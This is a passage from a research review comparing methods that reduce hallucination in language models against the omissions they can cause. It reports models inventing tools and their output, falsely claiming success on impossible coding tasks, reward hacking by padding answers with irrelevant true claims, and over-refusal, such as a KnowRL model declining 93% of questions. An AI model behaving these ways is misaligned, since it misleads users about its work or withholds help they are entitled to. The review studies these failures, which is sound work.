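AbstentionBench covers a wider range of requests. Its 20 datasets contain over 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright, either because the answer is unknown, out of date or subjective, or because the question has a false premise, lacks a key detail in its context or leaves the user's intention unclear. The main measure is the share of these questions on which the model abstains. A small language model classifies each response as an abstention or not, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

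Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the non-reasoning models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They did worse even on mathematics and science questions with the context removed, although they had been trained to reason in those subjects. Letting one of them reason for longer made it more accurate on answerable questions but no better at abstaining. Its reasoning often expressed doubt that its final answer left out.

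Kirichenko and colleagues also followed one model, Tülu 3, through its training. SFT and DPO improved abstention on most kinds of question, but abstention on questions with missing context fell sharply during SFT. They suspect that the training examples contained too few such questions. A model trained only on requests that include all the necessary information learns to answer as though every request does. The final stage, reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, then reduced abstention further.

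A system prompt describing when the model should not answer helped both kinds of model. It hardly increased the share of abstentions that were unwarranted, so at least on this test the models could be more careful without declining indiscriminately.

### The Reasoning Trap: inventing tools

An agent can invent a tool as well as a fact. A model with no clock that is asked for the time in a town may write a call to a time function that doesn't exist, make up the result and report it to the user.

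In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested how models respond when a tool they need is missing, using 296 tools and two queries for each. In one test, the user names the tool but the model has no tools. In the other, the model has only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. People checked that every query was impossible without the missing tool. A judge counted a response as a hallucination if it made up a tool or misused the irrelevant one.

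They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on tasks that need tools, once with a reasoning step before each action and once without. They also tried two remedies on the reasoning version. The last column shows how well each model did on separate tool tasks it could complete.

| Model | Hallucinated, no tool | Hallucinated, irrelevant tool | Reward on tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
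| Trained without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained with reasoning | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |
| With reasoning, then a warning in the prompt | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| With reasoning, then DPO | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

Training with reasoning doubled the reward on tool tasks and made the model invent or misuse a tool almost every time it lacked the right one. Its score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, fell only from 62.4 to 59.8, so this was not a general failure to follow instructions. Training on school mathematics, without tools, also raised the hallucination rate.

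Yin and colleagues conclude that reasoning is more closely linked to the problem than reinforcement learning is. The comparison supports this imperfectly, because the version without reasoning also learned much less about using tools. Reasoning does not always have such a large effect. Qwen3-8B, a newer model with optional reasoning, invented a tool in 4.1% of the no-tool cases without reasoning and 5.4% with it, a difference of about four responses. With an irrelevant tool, though, its rate rose from 36.2% without reasoning to 56.8% with it.

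The prompt warned the model not to use any tool it hadn't been given, but this barely helped. AbstentionBench's prompt may have worked better because it described when to abstain instead of only forbidding an action, though the models and tasks also differed.

DPO worked better. In some preference pairs, the needed tool was absent, and the chosen response admitted this while the rejected one made up the tool and its output. To stop the model from becoming passive, other pairs included the tool, with a chosen response that used it correctly and a rejected one that refused evasively.

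Even so, the reward on tool tasks fell from 0.45 to 0.34, which erased nearly half of the gain from reinforcement learning. The model still hallucinated more than it had before any of this training. Yin and colleagues don't say whether the reward fell because the model refused tasks it could have done, which would be over-refusal, or because it used tools badly.

They tested one DPO recipe on one model, which is too little evidence for their claim that the trade-off is unavoidable. Shi and colleagues got a smaller trade-off by mixing impossible cases into the reinforcement learning itself. Doing that may sacrifice less than correcting the habit afterwards, but nobody seems to have compared the two on the same task.

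### Missing images and broken tools in commercial models

OpenAI used the mixed approach for GPT-5. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI gave the model tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. Some were coding tasks with an obstacle, such as no network access. In others, tools returned errors or OpenAI had removed important content from the request.

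In similar tests, OpenAI asked questions about charts it had deleted, broke the browsing tool, and set impossible coding tasks. The table shows how often the reasoning version of each model gave a deceptive response, for example by answering anyway or falsely claiming success. The figures for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 come from OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which splits the missing-chart test by how strictly the prompt limited the form of the answer.

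| Test | o3 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing chart, all prompts | 87% | 9% | – | – |
| Missing chart, strict output rules | – | – | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Missing chart, lenient output rules | – | – | 34.1% | 54% |
| Broken browsing tool | 61% | 11% | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Impossible coding task | 47% | 17% | 17.6% | 25.6% |

GPT-5 did far better than its predecessor, o3, on tests that closely resembled the training tasks. On AbstentionBench, which OpenAI did not design, the share of questions on which the model rightly abstained rose only from 44% for o3 to 53% for GPT-5. The two models differ in many other ways, so the new training may not explain all of the improvement.

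The improvement on missing charts did not last. OpenAI may have changed the test between the two cards, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 took the same version. OpenAI found that some prompts contained rules such as "Only output an integer", and that GPT-5.2 put such rules ahead of abstaining. A model can't follow that rule and also report that the chart is missing. A reward that checks only the format would favour an invented number, just as it would favour invented sources. Training for stricter instruction-following can therefore undo training against invention. This explains only part of the decline, because the rate of invention also rose by 20 points under lenient rules.

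On some of the coding tasks, the request didn't match the software GPT-5.2 was given, and the model tried to write the missing software from scratch. OpenAI considers this arguably benign because the model made a real attempt and didn't falsely claim success, but the user may still get a large program they never wanted. Such failures are much rarer in everyday use, where OpenAI's monitors flagged 1.6% of GPT-5.2's responses as deceptive in any way, down from 7.7% for GPT-5.1.

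Anthropic runs similar tests on its Claude models. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of its results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model responded honestly 84.8% of the time when a tool was unavailable, 93.8% when context was missing and 80.0% when the question had a false premise. The best earlier Claude models had scored 61.8%, 80.8% and 76.0%. Honesty improved least on false premises, perhaps because spotting one takes knowledge of the subject as well as a careful reading of the prompt.

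Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reported that the model was less likely than previous ones to hallucinate inputs or falsely claim to have finished a task. However, when answering factual questions from memory, it abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Inventing inputs and guessing at facts are apparently separate behaviors, so a model may improve on one without improving on the other.

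### Do these remedies make models stop too soon?

Many requests with a missing input can still be partly fulfilled. If someone asks for a comparison of three articles and attaches two, the best response compares those two and says that the third is missing. Replying only "I don't have the third article" would be honest, but it would omit most of what the user wanted.

None of these studies measured how often a model withholds partial help it could have given. Shi and colleagues rewarded only a final answer of "I don't know", so "If the numbers start at 1, the answer is 7" would have received no reward. Yin and colleagues removed queries that a model could partly answer from its own knowledge, which made invention easier to measure but left no partial help to give. AbstentionBench counts a helpful partial answer and a bare refusal equally as successes. OpenAI trained GPT-5 on some tasks that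 were only partly impossible, but did not publish how much of the possible part the model completed.

There is some indirect evidence. When Mythos Preview lacked a tool, it tended to say so and offer an alternative, where earlier Claude models often made up the tool's output. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) includes a measure of unnecessary requests for confirmation, which are one kind of needless halt. It also reports that GPT-5.4 asks for context much less often than GPT-5.2 in conversations about health. GPT-5.4 does better than GPT-5.2 when the user has already supplied enough information, but worse when something may be missing.

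A reward can distinguish a good response from one that only admits an input is missing if it gives credit for the part of the task that can be done. For example, a checklist for the three-article request could award 1 point for saying that an article is missing and 2 for comparing the two supplied, and deduct 3 for inventing the contents of the third.

| Response | Reward for finishing the task | Reward for admitting the gap | Checklist |
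|---|---|---|---|
| Compares three articles, one of them invented | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Says that one is missing and stops | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Compares the two supplied and says that one is missing | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Only the checklist ranks the three responses as a user would. Rewarding the model for finishing encourages it to invent the missing input. A reward for admitting the gap removes that incentive but gives the model no reason to compare the two articles. Training could easily teach it to stop instead, because stopping takes less work and carries less risk of error.

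A developer could build such a checklist with little work by taking a complete request and its existing checklist, deleting one input from the request, and dropping the items that depended on it. The remaining items describe what the model should still do.

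## Do the reported gains hold up in a common test?

Developers usually test a training method with models, questions and judges of their own choosing, so their results are hard to compare and may not carry over to other models. Amatya and colleagues independently tried to reproduce the published results of FLAME, FactAlign, KnowRL, FactGRPO and FAITH. They then applied all five methods to the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and ran the same tests on each version. They could not fully reproduce any method's published results, and no method substantially improved on the model it started from.

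### Repeating the original experiments

FLAME, which trains a model partly on its own answers, did fairly well in the repeat. At the original size of 70 billion parameters, its biographies were 2.6 points more precise than those from ordinary training, compared with 5.6 points in the published results. But a judge preferred its answers to the ordinary model's only 37.7% of the time, against 51.2% in the original. Amatya and colleagues had to use different reward models and a newer judge, which may account for some of the difference. If the lower figure is right, FLAME made answers more accurate but less often preferred, a trade-off that Lin and colleagues' test did not show.

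FactAlign, which labels individual sentences as good or bad, gave the most encouraging result. Amatya and colleagues used 190 prompts to compare the model its developers had released with the Llama model it was built from. The released model invented less while still making about 46 claims per answer. Supported claims rose from 30.5 to 32.4 per answer, and unsupported ones fell from 14.7 to 12.0. When they retrained a smaller model without the general preference data, its score fell.

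The released KnowRL model's gain was much less useful because it came from refusing far more questions. On 500 SimpleQA questions, its accuracy on attempted questions rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, in line with the published gain, but refusals rose from 10.2% to 93.0% and correct answers fell from nine to two.

KnowRL's behaviour also depended heavily on the training settings, even with the same reward for declining. In one run, Amatya and colleagues began with SFT and used the learning rate given in the paper, and the model almost never declined. Four other runs skipped SFT, used the higher learning rate in the released code, or did both, and all four ended with the model declining about 97% to 100% of the training questions.

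The other two repeats were less complete. FactGRPO, which rewards precision and detail, received about a tenth of the published training. Precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on factual instructions, but supported claims fell by about 10% on each. In the original, precision and supported claims both rose. FAITH, which describes the model's knowledge in the prompt, gained 0.33 points of precision from reinforcement learning; the comparable published gain was 1.20.

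### Five methods on one model

For the common test, Amatya and colleagues used about 490 biographies and 250 factual instructions and scored the answers with VERISCORE. The table shows the biography results. Claim-count recall uses K = 20, and unsupported claims are the total minus the supported ones. "Untrained" refers to the model that Meta had already trained to follow instructions, before any of the five methods was applied.

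| Method | Precision | Claim-count recall | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.351 | 0.472 | 12.0 | 15.6 |
| FLAME | 0.338 | 0.436 | 10.6 | 12.9 |
| FactAlign | 0.343 | 0.468 | 11.7 | 15.4 |
| KnowRL | 0.281 | 0.440 | 11.3 | 18.5 |
| FactGRPO | 0.342 | 0.466 | 10.1 | 15.3 |
| FAITH | 0.374 | 0.019 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

FAITH has the highest precision because it generates very little text. Its SFT examples have short answers, and training on them cut the average biography from 274 words to 3 in the earlier repeat.

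KnowRL did worse on both measures. Its reward was designed for short questions with known answers, and on biographies the model wrote more but got more of it wrong. FLAME made fewer correct and incorrect claims, which lowered its claim-count recall without a measurable gain in precision. On the factual instructions, no method significantly improved precision, and both FLAME and FactAlign had significantly lower claim-count recall than the untrained model.

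The models also answered 1,000 short SimpleQA questions:

| Method | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 34 | 154 | 812 |
| FLAME | 32 | 117 | 851 |
| FactAlign | 32 | 155 | 813 |
| KnowRL | 32 | 146 | 822 |
| FactGRPO | 52 | 534 | 414 |
| FAITH | 49 | 951 | 0 |

The model trained with FactGRPO gave 18 more correct answers than the untrained model and 380 more wrong ones. It had apparently learned from the example answers in SFT to attempt questions it couldn't answer. The reward is not the main cause of the extra wrong answers, because the model declined about as rarely after SFT alone. FLAME's change was more useful, with 37 fewer wrong answers and only 2 fewer correct ones.

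SFT also accounted for most of the changes elsewhere. In the methods with a separate SFT stage, the later preference tuning or reinforcement learning changed precision and F1 on long answers by less than three points, and none of these changes was statistically significant. Amatya and colleagues suggest that SFT had already fixed the format and length of the answers, leaving the later stage little room to change the scores.

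### True claims that don't answer the question

When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, a model trained with FactGRPO wrote that it had no information about him. It added that garden designers consider climate and soil, and named some famous ones. Nearly all of this was true, so the response scored 0.93 out of 1 on the precision part of the reward. When asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, the model mostly described the singer Kiri Te Kanawa and scored 0.67.

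A response that only admitted not knowing Suarez would have scored zero because it contained no claims. The reward therefore encourages a model to follow an honest admission with unrelated facts, and claim-count recall has the same flaw.

FactGRPO's reward includes a judge meant to prevent this, but the judge can add at most 0.1. The two examples come from a run that left the judge out by mistake. When Amatya and colleagues repeated the training with the judge, the results barely changed, and responses with more irrelevant true claims still tended to earn higher rewards.

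To measure how irrelevant claims affected the scores, the evaluators had a language model label each claim as relevant or irrelevant, and credited only claims that were both supported and relevant. The table shows precision before and after this filter for the methods that produced long answers.

| Method | Biographies | Factual instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.351 → 0.283 | 0.618 → 0.491 |
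| FLAME | 0.338 → 0.294 | 0.621 → 0.500 |
| FactAlign | 0.343 → 0.284 | 0.598 → 0.484 |
| KnowRL | 0.281 → 0.237 | 0.582 → 0.471 |
| FactGRPO | 0.342 → 0.301 | 0.624 → 0.471 |

Filtering lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on factual instructions. The true drops are probably smaller, because the filter seems to have removed many claims it should have kept. Two of the researchers checked 300 claims by hand, and where they agreed, the filter was correct on 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed.

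Amatya and colleagues describe the irrelevant claims as reward hacking by FactGRPO. The reward allows such claims, but the paper's results don't show that training made them much more common. About 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained them, the lowest share of any method that answered at length. The filter also lowered precision on biographies more for the untrained model than for FactGRPO. But on factual instructions, it lowered FactGRPO's precision the most. A full training run might have made irrelevant claims more common, as happened when Chen, Kulikov and colleagues rewarded detail without the judge.

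FactGRPO was also the only method with a significant gain, apart from FAITH, whose answers were very short. With the filter, FactGRPO's F1 score on biographies was 0.342, against 0.325 for the untrained model. The gain is small, and it loses statistical significance if K rises from 20 to 23. It also depends on scoring each biography separately and averaging the scores, with a zero for any biography that makes no claims. If all the claims are pooled instead, the share that is both supported and relevant is lower for FactGRPO (35%) than for the untrained model (about 38%).

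### How much the common test can show

Amatya and colleagues tested one 8-billion-parameter model and updated only small adapters (sets of added weights) instead of the whole model. They trained it once with each method, so we can't tell how much the results would vary by chance. FactGRPO received about a tenth of its published amount of training, so its result is weak evidence of what the full method can do.

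The test also put FLAME at a disadvantage because the example answers came from people and from Llama-2 70B instead of from the model being trained. Amatya and colleagues compared FLAME with a finished product from Meta, which is harder to beat than the ordinary instruction training that FLAME's developers had compared it with.

The measurements are also unreliable. In the manual check, 97% of the claims VERISCORE had accepted were supported, but so were 35% of those it had rejected. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points for the methods that gave long answers, and the ranking changed. FactGRPO moved from slightly below the untrained model to significantly above it.

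The common test is therefore good evidence that these gains don't transfer easily to another model on a modest budget, but weaker evidence that the methods don't work. The released FactAlign model, at least, performed as its developers reported. Amatya and colleagues did not test KLCF, which uses a checklist of known facts, or VERI-DPO, which controls the amount of content in its preference pairs, so neither method has had an independent check of this kind.

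### Two studies of image models

Studies of models that describe images seem to disagree about whether reducing inventions increases omissions. Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, found that methods which reduce inventions also tend to make models mention fewer of the objects in a picture. Si and colleagues found that existing methods reduce omissions but add inventions. Both groups studied methods that adjust a model's choice of words as it writes, without training it, so their results are more relevant to the trade-off than to how to train a model.

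Fazli and colleagues tried six such methods on three models. The table shows their results when LLaVA-1.5, a model that both groups used, described 500 photographs. The last column gives the share of objects in the photographs that the descriptions mentioned.

| Method | Sentences with an invented object | Real objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6% | 79.6% |
| VCD | 53.8% | 80.0% |
| M3ID | 56.2% | 82.2% |
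| AGLA | 55.2% | 78.2% |
| AFTER | 39.6% | 76.5% |
| CAAC | 38.2% | 74.4% |
| CEI | 31.0% | 68.6% |

The choice of methods explains most of the apparent disagreement. Both groups tested VCD, which compares the model's predictions for the original picture and a distorted copy, and favours words that depend on the original. In Fazli and colleagues' results, VCD increased inventions in all six combinations of model and test and increased coverage in five, which matches what Si and colleagues found. AFTER, CAAC and CEI mostly had the opposite effect, but Si and colleagues didn't test them.

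The two groups also define hallucination differently. Si and colleagues count omissions as hallucinations, while Fazli and colleagues use the word only for inventions and measure omission as lost coverage. A method said to "reduce hallucination" could therefore make a model mention either more objects or fewer.

The metrics matter less for VCD, but they leave a gap in the evidence for Si and colleagues' own method. Si and colleagues counted omissions only in answers to yes-or-no questions. In written descriptions they counted only invented objects, and their method cut the share of sentences containing one from 50.2% to 46.8%. They didn't measure how many of the real objects the descriptions mentioned, so we can't tell whether the descriptions also left out more of them.

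Fazli and colleagues report correlations between hallucination and coverage of 0.73 and 0.70 on two tests. Both figures are for one model, LLaVA-NeXT, and rest on only seven points (six methods and the model with no method applied). Neither reaches the correlation of about 0.75 needed for statistical significance at the usual 5% level with so few points. Their full results for the photographs support the pattern, with correlations of about 0.9 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.8 for InstructBLIP. On the other test, AMBER, the correlation is about 0.8 for LLaVA-1.5 but only 0.2 for InstructBLIP.

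A correlation doesn't measure how much coverage a model loses for each invention it avoids, and that loss can be small. On AMBER, AFTER cut LLaVA-NeXT's hallucination rate from 50.3% to 35.6%, while coverage fell only from 61.1% to 58.7%. With LLaVA-1.5, AFTER improved both slightly. CEI's tradeoff in the table above is much worse, because the descriptions lost 11 points of coverage.

### What the large developers report

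OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish more about invention than about omission. Aigazine reports that 5.8% of responses from the reasoning version of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 contained at least one major error, compared with 8.8% for GPT-5.1 and 7.3% for GPT-5. The advertised fall of 30% to 40% is therefore mostly relative to GPT-5.1, which did worse than GPT-5. The fall from GPT-5 was about a fifth. OpenAI has since released newer models.

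Anthropic's reports on its Claude models describe both improvements and regressions. Sonnet 5 hallucinated markedly less than Sonnet 4.6. But Anthropic also found that Opus 5 gave a surprising number of confident answers when it was unsure. Mythos 5.1 declines to answer less often than Mythos 5, but its net accuracy on factual questions was slightly lower once its extra mistakes were counted against it.

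Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. Its main index adds points for correct answers, subtracts them for wrong ones and counts a refusal as zero, on a scale from −100 to +100. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026), Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54. That score alone doesn't show how often a model invents or withholds answers, because a model could get it by answering 77% of the questions correctly and 23% wrongly, or by answering 54% correctly and declining the rest.

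The score doesn't show that Gemini 4 Carbon is the least likely model to hallucinate, although Tom's Hardware reads it that way. *Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter article, reports that Claude Fable 5 had earlier led the same index and given the most correct answers. Yet it ranked only 15th on a separate measure of how often a model declines, instead of answering wrongly, on the questions it doesn't get right. It led because it answered more questions correctly, even though it often guessed on the others.

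In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi notes that hallucinations are down in Argon, a related Google model, but also that Google chose different older models for different comparisons so that Argon always came out ahead.

Google's FACTS benchmark also measures omission directly in one of its four parts, where answers to questions about images must include the essential facts and avoid contradictions (The Decoder, *FACTS benchmark shows that even top AI models struggle with the truth*). Gemini 3 Pro, the leading model in December 2025, scored 46.1% on that part and 68.8% overall, according to *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025). Google DeepMind (2025) reports that scores on the image part were generally the lowest of the four. The completeness requirement may be one reason, though questions about images may simply be harder. Because one score covers both requirements, we can't tell how many answers failed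 by leaving something out.

### How the training methods compare

The table compares the main families of training method. The results come from the researchers who developed each method, except where a repeat or the common test is mentioned.

| Training method | Invention | Omission | How researchers measured omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar or self-written SFT examples (FLAME, NOVA) | Fell, but FLAME showed no gain in precision in the common test | Unclear; the number of true facts changed little or rose | Counts of true facts, whether or not the user needed them |
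| DPO towards the most precise answer | Fell | Probably rose, with 20% to 29% fewer true facts than after ordinary DPO | Counts of true facts |
| DPO on pairs with similar amounts of content (VERI-DPO) | Fell, but much less on later patients | Unclear; supported claims rose or stayed level | Counts of supported claims, and two reviewers' preferences |
| DPO towards fuller translations | Fell | Fell by more | People graded omissions |
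| Rewards for precision, detail and quality (FactGRPO) | Roughly halved, but hardly changed in a much shorter repeat | Unclear; supported claims rose in the original and fell in the repeat | Counts of supported claims |
| Reward based on facts the model knows (KLCF) | Fell | Probably fell slightly | Claim-count recall, and a checklist for the training questions |
| Rubric reward that penalises unneeded text (FORK) | Little change | Fell | Share of the rubric that the answer covered |
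| Rewards for meeting constraints | Rarely measured | Fell | Programs or judges checked each constraint |
| Training to cite documents and decline (Trust-Align) | Fell | Rose on two of three tests | Share of the needed facts in the documents that the answer stated |
| Reward for support, plus a checklist | Fell | Fell | Share of the checklist that the answer covered |
| Rewards for declining (TruthRL, KnowRL) | Fell | Rose, by anything from a little to a lot | Correct answers lost |
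| Training to mark unreliable reasoning | Fell | Probably rose slightly | Claim-count recall |
| Training on impossible requests | Fell for missing inputs | Probably rose slightly | Solvable problems that the model no longer solved, but not partial help withheld |
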